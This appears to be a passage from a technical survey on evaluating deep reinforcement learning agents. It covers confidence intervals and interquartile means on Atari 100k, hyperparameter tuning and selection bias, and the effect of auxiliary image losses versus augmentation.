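In the example, one draw might give 0, 0.30 and 0.30 for game A, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30 for B, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.60 for C, and 1.00, 2.00 and 2.00 for D. After dropping the lowest three and the highest three, the IQM of this draw is 2.50 ÷ 6 = 0.417. The example is small enough to count every possible draw, and the middle 95% have IQMs from 0.30 to 0.43. That range is the interval for the agent's IQM of 0.38, so a rival with an IQM of 0.41 would not have a convincing lead.

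Pooling the games makes this workable with few runs, because three runs on each of 26 games give 78 numbers to draw from, compared with three for a single game.

### Performance profiles and the probability of improvement

A single average can't show whether an agent does moderately well everywhere or brilliantly on a few games. A performance profile can, because it plots the fraction of all runs that score above each threshold τ:

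fraction above τ = (1/M) Σₘ (1/N) Σₙ [1 if run n on game m scores above τ, otherwise 0]

where M is the number of games and N the number of runs per game. In the four-game example, 8 of the 12 runs score above 0.25, so the curve stands at 67% there. Only 2 of the 12 score above 1, so by human level it has fallen to 17%. When every score is positive or zero, the area under the whole curve equals the mean.

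If one agent's curve lies above another's everywhere, the mean, the median of all runs and the IQM will all favour that agent, so the choice of average hardly matters. But curves often cross. At 200 million frames, the curve for IQN, a successor to DQN that predicts the spread of returns, was above Rainbow's for scores over twice human level and below it for lower scores. Rainbow is therefore the better choice for someone who wants an agent that is adequate on every game, even if IQN has the better average.

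The probability of improvement measures how often one agent beats another, regardless of the margin. For each game, the researcher compares every run of agent X with every run of agent Y and counts the share that X wins, with a tie counting as half. The probability of improvement is the average of these shares over the games. If X scores 0.3 and 0.5 on a game and Y scores 0.2 and 0.4, X wins three of the four pairings, so its share is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that neither agent has an edge.

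This is the chance that a random run of X beats a random run of Y on a random game. It is easy to misread as the chance that X is the better method. If both agents' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a probability of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.36 standard deviations between their averages, and 70% to a gap of 0.74. Gaps of that size can be real but are hard to detect. By the formula given earlier for a single task, detecting the smaller one would take about 120 runs per method, and the larger about 29.

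### The same tools on other benchmarks

Agarwal and colleagues then applied these tools to results on three other benchmarks, mostly using runs from the original researchers. Unlike the Atari 100k study, this was a reanalysis of small samples, so it can show that the evidence for a claim was weak but not that the claim was false.

On standard Atari with 200 million frames, *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* reported a higher median for Munchausen-IQN, a variant of IQN, than for Rainbow, but the intervals for the two agents overlap. The intervals for C51, an early distributional agent, and a DQN trained with the Adam optimiser also overlap.

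Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence that two agents perform equally well. If both averages have a standard error of s, each 95% interval extends 1.96s either side of its average, so the intervals overlap until the averages are 3.92s apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a difference is statistically significant once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. Differences between 2.77s and 3.92s are therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. For this reason, the team recommends computing an interval for the difference.

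Papers on learning from images commonly use six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 100,000 or 500,000 steps of training. The team compared nine methods on these tasks, including CURL, DrQ, SUNRISE and Dreamer, an early version of DreamerV3. Every paper except Dreamer's had claimed that its method beat at least one of the others. The team resampled the runs 200,000 times and ranked the methods each time. Most methods did not consistently rank above the ones their papers had claimed to beat.

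The team conclude from this that many of the reported improvements are spurious. "Unproven" would be a safer word, because six tasks with around ten runs each can't separate methods whose scores are close, and a small real gain would look the same as no gain.

Procgen is a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, so researchers can test agents on levels they have not seen. Papers usually divide each score by that of PPO, the standard baseline, but a few games then produce ratios large enough to dominate the mean. The team recommend scaling scores between each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead. With ten runs per game, they found that several claimed improvements had a probability of improvement of only 50% to 70%. UCB-DrAC had a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR, the method it was reported to improve on, so if anything it was slightly worse.

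### What the intervals leave out

A confidence interval over runs measures only variation due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues state that their tools apply to performance after tuning. They ran each agent with its published settings, apart from a few exceptions they list, so the results still reflect any differences in how carefully the original researchers tuned the agents. With 100 runs per game, SPR's lead over DER is solid as a ranking of the two agents as configured, but the rerun doesn't establish why SPR does better.

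In their Control Suite analysis, for example, the Dreamer scores come from a version with settings changed to suit small amounts of data, including higher learning rates and more training at the start. Later methods would probably have looked better against the original settings, and the intervals could have been just as narrow.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that researchers look for such causes much less often than they rank algorithms. In their survey of reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 131 of 144 non-theory papers ranked algorithms on benchmarks, while only 51 included an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works. Jordan and colleagues would rather researchers spent limited computing time on the second kind of experiment.

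The usual interval also assumes a fixed list of games. It estimates how the result would vary with new runs on the same 26 games, but a reader may care more about other games. To estimate how the result would vary with the choice of games, a researcher can redraw the games as well as the runs. In the four-game example, a draw might include game D twice and omit game B. With the original scores for each game, the IQM would then be 0.92 instead of 0.38. Agarwal and colleagues tried this on standard Atari and got much wider intervals. A secure lead on Atari 100k may therefore be weak evidence of how a method would compare on other games.

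Finally, with very few runs the intervals can be too narrow. A bootstrap only resamples the scores it has, and a few scores can be close together by chance. The team tested their method on 200 runs of DER by drawing small sets of runs and checking how often the interval contained the value from all 200. It worked well from about 10 runs per game, but with 3 runs the intervals missed that value too often. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must obey safety limits, reports 20 runs on each of eight tasks. The typical interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Yet on two tasks the three-run interval was narrower than the one from all 20 runs, because the first three scores happened to be close.

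Jordan and colleagues think more runs are needed, and they advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks, which gave them nearly exact true averages to check against. Part of the disagreement comes from their set-up. They used the mean, which is more sensitive to extreme scores, and compared all eight algorithms at once, which requires far stricter intervals than comparing two. Their measure also divides scores by other algorithms' results. The DER test covers only one agent on one benchmark, so "10 runs are enough" is a reasonable guide for Atari 100k but a guess elsewhere.

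*Confidence Intervals for the Interquartile Mean* (Burushkina and Thomas, 2026) derives intervals for the IQM with guaranteed coverage, so a 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. The standard bootstrap doesn't have this guarantee.

None of these intervals describes how much individual runs vary. As *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out, a confidence interval for a mean shrinks as runs accumulate, even if the agent's performance still varies just as much from run to run. Patterson and colleagues suggest tolerance intervals, which cover a chosen share of the runs, for readers who will train an agent only once. A performance profile serves a similar purpose.

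### Atari 100k in 2026

Over seven years, the gains on Atari 100k have been far larger than the noise. SimPLe's median in 2019 was around 10% of the human reference. In January 2026, Peng and colleagues reported a median of 77%, a mean of 182% and an IQM of 100.4% for EASimulus, which extends an existing world-model agent, Simulus, by also training it to predict which parts of the screen will change. They describe EASimulus as the first agent with a learned world model to exceed the human reference on IQM. It beats the human score on only 12 of the 26 games.

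The record excludes agents that search ahead through possible moves before each action. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) called one of them, EfficientZero V2, the best performer on the benchmark and also excluded it from its comparison. Among agents without a world model, the five-network ensemble that Feigenbaum and colleagues built on BBF reached 0.96 in November 2026.

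The latest improvements are much smaller than the progress since 2019. EASimulus scores 0.09 higher than Peng and colleagues' own rerun of Simulus (1.004 against 0.913). The ensemble scores 0.12 higher than BBF but beats it on only 15 of the 26 games. If each game were a coin flip, it would win at least 15 of them 28% of the time. Both studies used five runs per game.

*MHWA* (2026) gives a rough idea of the margin of error. It tested a world-model agent on 14 Atari games with three runs each and reported an IQM of 0.884, with an interval from 0.736 to 1.031. If runs on Atari 100k vary about as much, 130 scores (five runs on 26 games) would narrow that interval to roughly 0.08 either side, and the margin on a difference between two agents would be about 0.12. By that estimate, the ensemble's gain is borderline and EASimulus's gain is within the margin. The EASimulus idea has some further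 support, because the same addition also raised DreamerV3's IQM from 0.52 to 0.59, but that gain is also small for five runs.

Reporting has improved since 2021. According to Burushkina and Thomas, researchers increasingly use the IQM and typically report it with an interval. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* gives the median, mean and IQM with 95% bootstrap intervals over five runs per game, and Feigenbaum and colleagues include a performance profile. Practice is still uneven. Burchi and Timofte's TWISTER paper (2025) and *DyMoDreamer* (2025) both summarise their results by the mean and median. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports an IQM but describes its Atari 100k scores only as averages over "multiple random seeds", so readers cannot tell how wide an interval to expect.

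Even careful papers tend to have gaps where the evidence matters most. *NASDAQ* gives a bootstrap interval for each game for the agents its researchers ran, but not for DreamerV3, whose scores it copied from the DreamerV3 paper. The intervals are wide, as expected for single games with five runs. For example, SPR scores 180 on Bank Heist, with an interval from 34 to 432. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* uses five runs per game for its main comparison but three, with half as much training, for its ablations. The ablations need the extra runs more because they are better evidence of cause.

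## Does giving every method the same hyperparameters make a comparison fair?

Identical hyperparameters usually don't make a comparison fair, because someone chose the values to suit a particular method, and that method tends to do best with them. Running each agent 100 times per game doesn't remove this advantage, because more runs only give a more precise measurement of how the agents perform with those values. The alternatives have biases too, and the choice between them can decide which method wins.

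### Four ways to choose the settings

| Design | What the researcher does | Which method benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical values | Gives every method the same settings | The one whose designers chose those settings |
| Published values | Runs each method with the settings from its own paper | The one whose designers tuned it most, on the most similar benchmark |
| Equal tuning budget | Tries the same number of settings for each method and keeps the best | One that works over a wide range of settings, or whose good range the researcher already knows |
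| One setting for all games | Picks the single setting with the best average for each method | One that needs little adjustment between games |

Controlled comparisons usually give every method the same hyperparameters, so that the methods differ only in the component under test. If those values come from the baseline, the comparison tends to understate the new component, which might have worked better with a lower learning rate, for example. BarlowRL kept nearly all of DER's settings, so it may have performed worse than it could have.

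But a new method usually adds settings, and tuning them gives it extra chances to score well. Suppose a method adds an auxiliary loss to the baseline, and the researcher tries weights of 0, 0.1 and 1 for that loss on every game. A weight of 0 is the same as the baseline. If the researcher reports the score from the best weight for each game, the new method can't score below the baseline on any game, and chance differences between runs will usually put it ahead even if the loss is useless.

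Using published hyperparameters keeps a researcher's inexperience with a rival method from hurting its scores. But these values become less reliable the more the new benchmark differs from the original. Canonical Rainbow's poor scores at 100,000 interactions show how much a mismatch can hurt performance.

An equal tuning budget is hard to define. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) lists 16 hyperparameters for DQN and 25 for Rainbow. With three values for each, DQN has about 43 million combinations and Rainbow has 847 billion, so any real search covers only a small sample. A random sample of 25 settings has a 72% chance of including one from the best 5%. If a method works well in only 1% of its settings, the chance of finding one of them falls to 22%. Equal numbers of trials can also require very unequal amounts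 of computing, as the training times of SimPLe and OTRainbow show.

### How the tuning rule can change the winner

When both methods get the same settings and the same number of trials, a researcher still has to decide whether to pick the best setting for each game (per-game tuning) or the best single setting for all games (single-setting tuning). The table shows invented scores for two methods, each with two settings.

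| | Game X | Game Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, setting 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Method A, setting 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Method B, setting 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Method B, setting 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

With per-game tuning, method A scores 0.9 on game X with setting 1 and 0.8 on game Y with setting 2, for an average of 0.85. Method B uses setting 1 on both games and averages 0.70, so A wins by 0.15. With single-setting tuning, A averages 0.55 whichever setting the researcher picks, while B still averages 0.70, so B wins by 0.15.

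Both results are correct. Per-game tuning measures how well a method can do when its hyperparameters are searched again for every new problem, while single-setting tuning measures how well it does when one configuration must serve for all of them. A paper that tunes a new method per game but compares it with a baseline that uses one setting for all games mixes the two measurements, which favors the new method.

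### Measuring how much a method depends on tuning

The difference between the two averages measures how much a method relies on per-game tuning. Adkins and colleagues call it hyperparameter sensitivity and define it as

sensitivity = (average over environments of the best score in each) − (best average score of any single setting)

An environment here is one game or control task. Method A's sensitivity is 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30, and method B's is 0.

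Scores from different environments need a common scale before anyone can average them. Adkins and colleagues take the average return over the whole of training, so a fast learner scores higher, and convert it to

(score − 5th percentile) ÷ (95th percentile − 5th percentile)

where the percentiles come from the results of all the algorithms and settings they tried in that environment.

They then plot each algorithm on their performance-sensitivity plane, with sensitivity on the horizontal axis and the per-environment tuned score on the vertical axis. A reference algorithm, usually the baseline, sits at the centre, and a diagonal line runs through it. An algorithm above and to the left of the centre scores higher after tuning and is less sensitive. One above and to the right also scores higher after tuning but depends more on tuning.

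By the definition above, the single-setting score equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so every point on the diagonal has the same single-setting score as the reference. With one setting for everything, an algorithm above the diagonal would score higher than the reference, and one below it would score lower. With method B as the reference at the centre, method A's tuned score is 0.15 higher and its sensitivity is 0.30 higher, which puts it above the centre but below the diagonal.

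To try the method out, Adkins and colleagues compared plain PPO with six variants that normalise the quantities inside it in different ways. Rewards differ in size between environments, and many researchers expected that rescaling them would let the same settings work everywhere. They trained all seven versions on five simulated robots, using five values for each of four hyperparameters, which makes 625 settings. They ran each version 200 times per setting on each robot, for more than 4.3 million runs in all.

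None of the six variants raised performance and lowered sensitivity at once. Three of them normalise the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same situation. All three raised both the tuned score and sensitivity. For the common version, which subtracts the mean of each batch and divides by its standard deviation, performance rose more than sensitivity. For the other two, which divide by a running range of returns as DreamerV3 does, sensitivity rose more than performance. The flip occurs for these two, which beat plain PPO with per-environment tuning but trail it with a single setting.

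Compressing the large values that PPO learns to predict lowered performance and may have slightly raised sensitivity to hyperparameters. Normalising the observations may have reduced sensitivity a little, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

Sensitivity depends on the chosen environments and how finely the researcher searches. Someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding tasks on which every hyperparameter setting does well. Dropping any one of the five robots moved the points on the plane but mostly left them on the same side of plain PPO. The five robots are fairly similar, and Adkins and colleagues suggest that the compression might help where rewards vary more.

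Two algorithms can also have the same sensitivity even if one needs one hyperparameter tuned per game and the other needs dozens. Adkins and colleagues therefore count how many hyperparameters a researcher must tune per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some PPO variants, the score levelled off after three of the four hyperparameters were tuned, while for others it kept rising with each one tuned.

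### A benchmark that allows only one setting

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turned single-setting tuning into a standard procedure:

1. Run every setting of an algorithm a few times in every environment.
2. Convert each score to a common scale. They use the share of all recorded runs in that environment, from every algorithm and setting, that scored lower.
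3. Choose the setting with the highest average across environments.
4. Run that one setting many more times, for example 100, and report only those results.

One experiment compared four algorithms on six small control problems. With per-environment tuning, a DQN-style agent looked reliable on all six. With one setting for all six, it did worse than random play on Cliffworld and Lunar Lander, because the setting with the best average was a poor one for those two. The order of the four algorithms didn't change in this example, but a user would want to know about the failures.

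The procedure also guards against choosing a setting by luck. Patterson and colleagues used 250 runs of every combination to simulate 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the four algorithms with fewer runs. With three runs per setting, the ranking of the algorithms was wrong in 54% of the simulated papers on Cliffworld and 47% on Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-jointed arm. The error rates were 14% and 22% with 30 runs, and fell to 1% or less only with 100. Finding the best setting for each environment requires an accurate score for every combination of setting and environment. The setting with the best average can be found with far fewer runs, because the noise in the separate environments partly cancels.

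The best setting also depends on the statistic used to judge it. For DQN balancing a pole on a cart, one learning rate had the highest average score, another had the best lucky runs, and a third had the fewest disastrous runs.

A weakness of the common scale in step 2 is that adding another algorithm to the study changes every run's score, because the scale compares each run with all the others in the pool. This could change which setting an existing algorithm gets.

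### Which settings carry over

Whether identical or published values are reasonable depends on how well good settings transfer. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, using about 108,000 runs of DER and DrQ(ε) on the 26 games of Atari 100k. They varied 12 kinds of hyperparameter, with five runs per setting, and compared training for 100,000 interactions with training for 40 million frames, which is 100 times as much play.

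For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values from best to worst in each situation, treating values with overlapping results as tied, and measured how far the ranks moved. Suppose a batch size can be small, medium or large, and the three rank 1, 2, 3 on one game and 3, 2, 1 on another. The small and large batches each move two places, the largest possible shift, so each counts as 1. The medium batch doesn't move, so it counts as 0. The hyperparameter's score is the average, 0.67. A score of 0 means the order never changes, so a researcher can keep the old value in a new situation.

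Every hyperparameter scored below 0.5 between the two agents, so the best settings for one were mostly good for the other. Both agents use Q-learning and make the same number of updates, so this result is good support for using identical values across closely related methods, but it is little evidence about methods as different as Rainbow and SimPLe.

Most of the best settings did not transfer between the two amounts of training. The number of interactions per update mattered, as the history of DER would suggest, and so did Adam's ε, a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero. Researchers rarely consider ε worth tuning, but the ranking of DER's best values changed between the short and long runs. Reusing published values is therefore risky whenever the training budget changes, even for the same agent on the same games.

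Transfer between games was the worst. On Kangaroo and Gopher, the ranking of batch sizes was sometimes completely reversed. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that researchers often tune on three to five games and then evaluate on the whole suite, and they conclude that no single setting will do well on every game. That is a reason not to expect top scores from one setting, but it doesn't make single-setting comparisons unfair, since both methods face the same limit. Their score treats each hyperparameter separately, so it can't show whether combinations transfer.

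### How much tuning matters across 160,000 runs

In September 2026, Omi, Bae and colleagues published a tuning study that covered more algorithms and tasks than these three, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of graphics-card time. Their agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded play, and never acted in the game during training. The exact figures may not hold for agents such as Rainbow, which create their own data by playing.

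Half the datasets come from games with a fixed list of actions, nearly all of them Atari games. For each Atari game, they recorded 100,000 game states to match Atari 100k. The other half of the datasets come from continuous-control tasks such as moving simulated robots. They aimed to try 200 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm on each dataset, with one training run per setting.

| | Atari and similar | Continuous control |
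|---|---|---|
| Best score found | Kept rising over the whole search | Rose mostly in the first 25–50 trials |
| Ranking of the algorithms | Mostly settled after 10–25 trials | Settled more slowly than the scores |
| Most influential setting | The learning rate, for every algorithm | Different for different algorithms and datasets |

On Atari, a modest search was enough to rank the algorithms, though not to find their best scores. Part of the steady rise in the best score over 200 single runs must be luck, because the highest score goes up with more runs even when the settings are equally good. In continuous control, a researcher could find strong settings for every algorithm and still rank the algorithms wrongly.

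Tuning also changed conclusions. On 49 continuous-control datasets, the algorithm BCQ beat IQL when both used published or closely matched settings, but IQL beat BCQ after tuning. On Atari, one of the simplest algorithms did best. It copies the actions in the higher-scoring part of the recorded play and does no value learning.

Omi and colleagues found that in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset they tested, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between repeated runs of one setting. They conclude that extra seeds can't make up for a poor search. The 92% figure covers every setting they tried, including bad ones that an experienced researcher would avoid. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much between settings as between runs. The search therefore matters more than additional runs for a baseline that nobody has tuned on the task, but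 the two are equally important for a baseline that is already near its best.

They also tested an alternative that takes less computation than full tuning. For each of six algorithms, they took the best 10% of trials on a set of training environments and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. On 25 environments not used to choose these values, the new defaults reached an interquartile mean of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for a standard software library's defaults and 0.93 for full tuning. The new defaults therefore achieved about half the gain from full tuning without any tuning trials on the new environments.

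### SUNRISE and the best of eight settings

Per-game tuning creates another problem when researchers report the same runs they used to choose the best setting. SUNRISE, which combines several networks, had a higher published score than DER on Atari 100k. Its designers tried eight settings per game, with three runs each, and reported the average of the best three.

Agarwal and colleagues tested how much of the gain this rule could produce by itself. They applied it to DER with a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect on the agent. The eight "settings" were therefore eight groups of three runs of the same agent, which differed only by chance, and they reported the best group for each game. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's gain over DER.

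The size of the bias follows from the formula for the highest of several noisy scores. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of three runs has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √3, or 0.58σ. The highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so

bias = 1.42 × 0.58σ ≈ 0.82σ

On a game where DER's human-normalised scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the rule adds about 0.08 even though the agent has not improved. For comparison, DER's interquartile mean over all 26 games is about 0.18. The next table gives the bias, in units of σ, for other designs.

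| Settings tried | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

These figures apply when all the settings are equally good. If one is clearly better than the others, luck has less effect on which one the researcher picks, and the bias is smaller. Adding runs per setting reduces the bias slowly. Adding games doesn't reduce it, because the researcher picks the highest-scoring setting separately for each game, so the scores are biased upward on every game and averaging over 26 games doesn't cancel the bias.

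Choosing one setting for all the games reduces the bias much more. Averaging over 26 equally noisy games divides the noise by √26, about 5, so the bias from picking the best of eight settings with three runs each falls from 0.82σ to 0.16σ. Using a single setting also tests whether a method works without being adjusted for each game.

### Reported seeds and fresh seeds

The simplest way to remove the bias is to rerun the chosen setting with new seeds and report only the new runs. As of late 2026, researchers still don't always do this.

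Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, tested a new offline method partly on five tasks in which a simulated robot arm works from images. On each task they tried nine settings with four seeds each, picked the setting with the best average and reported that same average. By the formula above, this can raise the reported score by up to 0.74 standard deviations. They disclose this selection rule. They also copied the rival methods' scores from earlier papers, so those methods were tuned differently.

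Even with the biased rule, Park and colleagues' method averaged 64.7% success, below one rival's 65.4% and another's 76.0%, and the true shortfall is probably somewhat larger. Five sets of four fresh runs would have added 20 runs to the 180 they had made. They were more careful on their main benchmark, which uses exact states instead of images. There they chose settings on one task in each environment, with three seeds, and then used those settings for all five tasks with eight seeds, so four of the five tasks had no influence on the choice.

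In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) proposed a policy update rule that gives less weight to uncertain value estimates, and added it to several existing algorithms. One of these was ReBRAC, an offline method, which they tested on four datasets of simulated walking robots. They left ReBRAC's own settings unchanged, tuned only the two settings that the new rule adds, and then retrained the best pair for each dataset with 20 additional seeds. They also reported results for a single pair used on all four datasets. That pair was the best choice on three of them and scored 50.3 instead of 50.9 on the fourth, so the new rule depends little on per-dataset tuning.

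| Dataset | ReBRAC | ReBRAC with the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| Hopper | 88.2 | 87.0 |
| Walker | 78.8 | 84.7 |
| Ant | 17.1 | 40.2 |

Fresh seeds make these scores trustworthy measurements, but they don't equalise the tuning. Two of the new rule's settings were tuned on these datasets, which favours it, while all other settings kept the values chosen for plain ReBRAC, which favours the baseline. Oren and colleagues note that retuning all the settings together might have improved their results. About four-fifths of the total gain comes from the ant dataset, where ReBRAC scores very low. Retuning ReBRAC on that dataset would show whether the new rule caused the improvement or made up for settings that didn't suit the task.

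### Algorithms, implementations and ease of tuning

If part of a reported gain disappears when the baseline is tuned with the same care, that part is a tuning gain. A well-known example on Atari is the distributional agent C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos published in 2017. C51 scored far above DQN, but they trained it with the Adam optimiser, whereas DQN's published scores came from RMSProp. Switching DQN to Adam closed much of the gap, and the two agents' confidence intervals overlap in the reanalysis by Agarwal and colleagues. Distributional learning may still help, but the improvement in the original comparison came partly from the optimiser.

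Castro argues from cases like this that an algorithm's score is often due mostly to its settings and not to its mathematical properties. Researchers define algorithms mathematically, which leaves the network, the optimiser and many other settings open, and then compare particular implementations. Besides the switch to Adam, he cites Rainbow's recovery against SimPLe, Henderson and colleagues' experiments on network designs and reward scaling, and the 108,000 runs on Atari. He co-wrote two of these four studies, but the other two reached the same conclusion independently.

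There is strong evidence that hyperparameter settings can produce gains as large as those claimed for new ideas. It is less certain that they usually do, because researchers tend to re-examine results they already doubt. Rainbow's lead over DQN with Adam is too large to be explained by the optimiser, and the ablations show that several of Rainbow's components matter.

One can accept Castro's facts and still reply that a method that reaches a good score with almost any reasonable settings is more useful than one that needs a long search to reach it, even if both have the same best score. Most people who apply reinforcement learning to a new problem can't run hundreds of trials, and on a real robot each trial may take days. Patterson and colleagues built their benchmark to encourage methods that are less sensitive to their settings. On this view, a mathematical idea can be valuable because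 it makes the settings matter less, and a comparison that tunes every method extensively for each game would hide that benefit.

Hessel and colleagues chose Adam for Rainbow because they found it less sensitive to the learning rate than RMSProp. That was a real advance, and DQN could use Adam as easily as C51 could.

The reply only works for methods that researchers have shown to be easier to tune. To show this, they need to measure the method's sensitivity to its hyperparameters, or test it with one fixed setting on games that weren't used to choose that setting. A good score with default settings isn't enough, because the designers may have chosen the defaults on the same games. A plausible reason to expect robustness isn't enough either, as the normalised versions of PPO demonstrate. Castro would probably agree, since he lists an agent's sensitivity to its hyperparameters among the things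 researchers must understand before their methods will transfer to new problems.

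## Do auxiliary image-learning losses help once every agent gets the same image augmentation?

On the DeepMind Control Suite, most auxiliary losses add little once the baseline gets the same image augmentation, though a few seem to help. The Atari results are too noisy and contradictory to support a general answer. Image augmentation randomly alters training images, for example by cropping them, in ways that should not change which action is best. Some well-known methods introduced an auxiliary loss and augmentation together, so their gains could have come from either.

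### How CURL learns from images

An agent that learns from pixels must learn what is on the screen as well as what to do. Its encoder, the part of the network that turns each image into a short list of numbers, learns slowly from rewards because they are often rare and carry little information about the image. A self-supervised loss instead trains the encoder on a task built from the images themselves.

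Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, used a contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to match two random crops of the same observation. Each update on the Control Suite works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 512 observations from the replay buffer. Each observation is a stack of three consecutive images.
2. Cut two random 84 × 84 windows from each 100 × 100 observation. All images in a stack get the same window, so that movement stays visible.
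3. Pass the first crop through the encoder to get a list of numbers q. Pass the second through a slowly changing copy of the encoder to get k.
4. Score every q against every k in the batch with the formula qᵀWk, where W is a learned table of weights.
5. Adjust the encoder and W so that each q scores highest with the k from its own observation, called k₊.

For each q, the loss is

loss = −ln [exp(qᵀWk₊) ÷ Σⱼ exp(qᵀWkⱼ)]

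where the sum runs over every k in the batch. Suppose a batch has four observations, and a crop scores 3 with its own partner and 1, 0 and 0 with the others. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, so the partner's share is 81% and the loss is 0.21. If the encoder could not tell the four apart, the share would be 25% and the loss 1.39.

On the Control Suite, CURL used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions in which one network picks actions and others estimate their value. CURL averaged 846 out of 1,000 over six tasks after 500,000 steps, compared with 216 for SAC with no contrastive loss and no cropping. But CURL both added the contrastive loss and trained SAC on cropped images, so the loss alone may not explain the gap. On Atari, CURL's reported lead over DER was small, and it disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues scored both agents by the same rule.

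Srinivas and colleagues ran one of the two tests needed to separate the effect of the contrastive loss from that of cropping. They used cropped images only for the contrastive loss, while SAC learned from whole images. This agent scored roughly twice as high as plain SAC, and most tasks improved further when SAC also learned from crops. The loss therefore helps an agent that has no augmentation. A separate paper ran the other test, cropping without the loss.

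### Cropping without the loss

In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) removed the contrastive loss and trained SAC directly on augmented images, a method they called RAD. Three of them had also written the CURL paper. The table gives average returns over the six tasks, calculated from the scores in the RAD paper.

| Agent | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
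|---|---|---|
| SAC, no augmentation | 152 | 218 |
| CURL | 560 | 847 |
| RAD | 717 | 898 |

RAD beat CURL on all six tasks at both training lengths. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because RAD used CURL's augmentation, random cropping, on only one task. On the other five, it used random translation, which places the whole image at a random position inside a slightly larger empty frame.

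A random crop both shifts the picture and hides part of its border. Laskin and colleagues tested these effects separately and found that shifting produced nearly all the benefit. On some tasks, shifting the image within a frame only two pixels larger was enough. This is probably because shifting an image does not change the value of the situation it depicts, so each stored image can serve as many slightly different training examples, and the network has less opportunity to memorise exact pixels.

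DrQ, the other augmentation-only method of 2020, shifts images by up to four pixels and also averages over several shifts. Its target is

target = r + γ × (1/K) Σₖ (estimated value of the next image under random shift k)

DrQ averages the target over K = 2 image shifts so that it depends less on which shift the agent draws. It also uses M = 2 shifts to average the estimates it is correcting. According to *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), which introduced DrQ, the method with K = M = 1 is the same as RAD apart from its settings and type of augmentation.

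In a later version of the CURL paper, Srinivas and colleagues accept that RAD and DrQ will probably score higher when rewards are plentiful, since these methods optimise only the reward. They argue that a contrastive loss is more useful when rewards are scarce or when one encoder must serve many tasks. They trained most of the encoder with the contrastive loss alone, and the agents still learned nearly as well on many tasks, though not on the running cheetah. This is a reasonable case for the loss, but it differs from the paper's original claim of data efficiency.

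### Nineteen losses on one agent

Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, ran the controlled comparison that earlier papers lacked. They tested 19 auxiliary losses in the same SAC agent, keeping the encoder, policy network, learning rate (0.001) and batch size (512) fixed. Each version trained for 100,000 simulator steps on the same six tasks with ten seeds. The agent repeats each action two to eight times, so it makes only 12,500 to 50,000 decisions in those steps.

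The losses fall into four families:

- **Matching crops (6).** These include CURL, two variants of it, and BYOL, DINO and SimSiam, which pull the descriptions of two crops together without pushing other images away.
- **Recognising a change (2).** The network identifies how far an image has been rotated, or whether two images are in the wrong order.
- **Rebuilding the image (2).** An autoencoder reconstructs the image from the encoder's numbers. A masked version fills in missing patches.
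- **Predicting part of a transition (9).** For example, the network predicts the reward from an image and an action, or the action from the images before and after it.

All of these agents trained on random crops from 100 × 100 to 84 × 84. Removing the auxiliary loss from any of them gives the same agent, SAC-Aug(100), so that is the right baseline.

Li and colleagues ranked the agents by a Relative Score. For each of the six tasks, they subtracted the average of all agents from an agent's interquartile mean and divided by the standard deviation between agents. They added up the six results to get the agent's score. The table also gives the average return, calculated from their per-task scores.

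| Agent | Auxiliary loss | Average return | Relative Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no augmentation | None | 160 | −8.9 |
| SAC-Aug(100) | None | 513 | 1.0 |
| CURL | Contrastive | 524 | 1.1 |
| Predict-Reward | Reward prediction | 604 | 3.8 |
| DrQ with the same crop | None | 629 | 3.9 |
| DINO | Matching crops | 638 | 4.0 |
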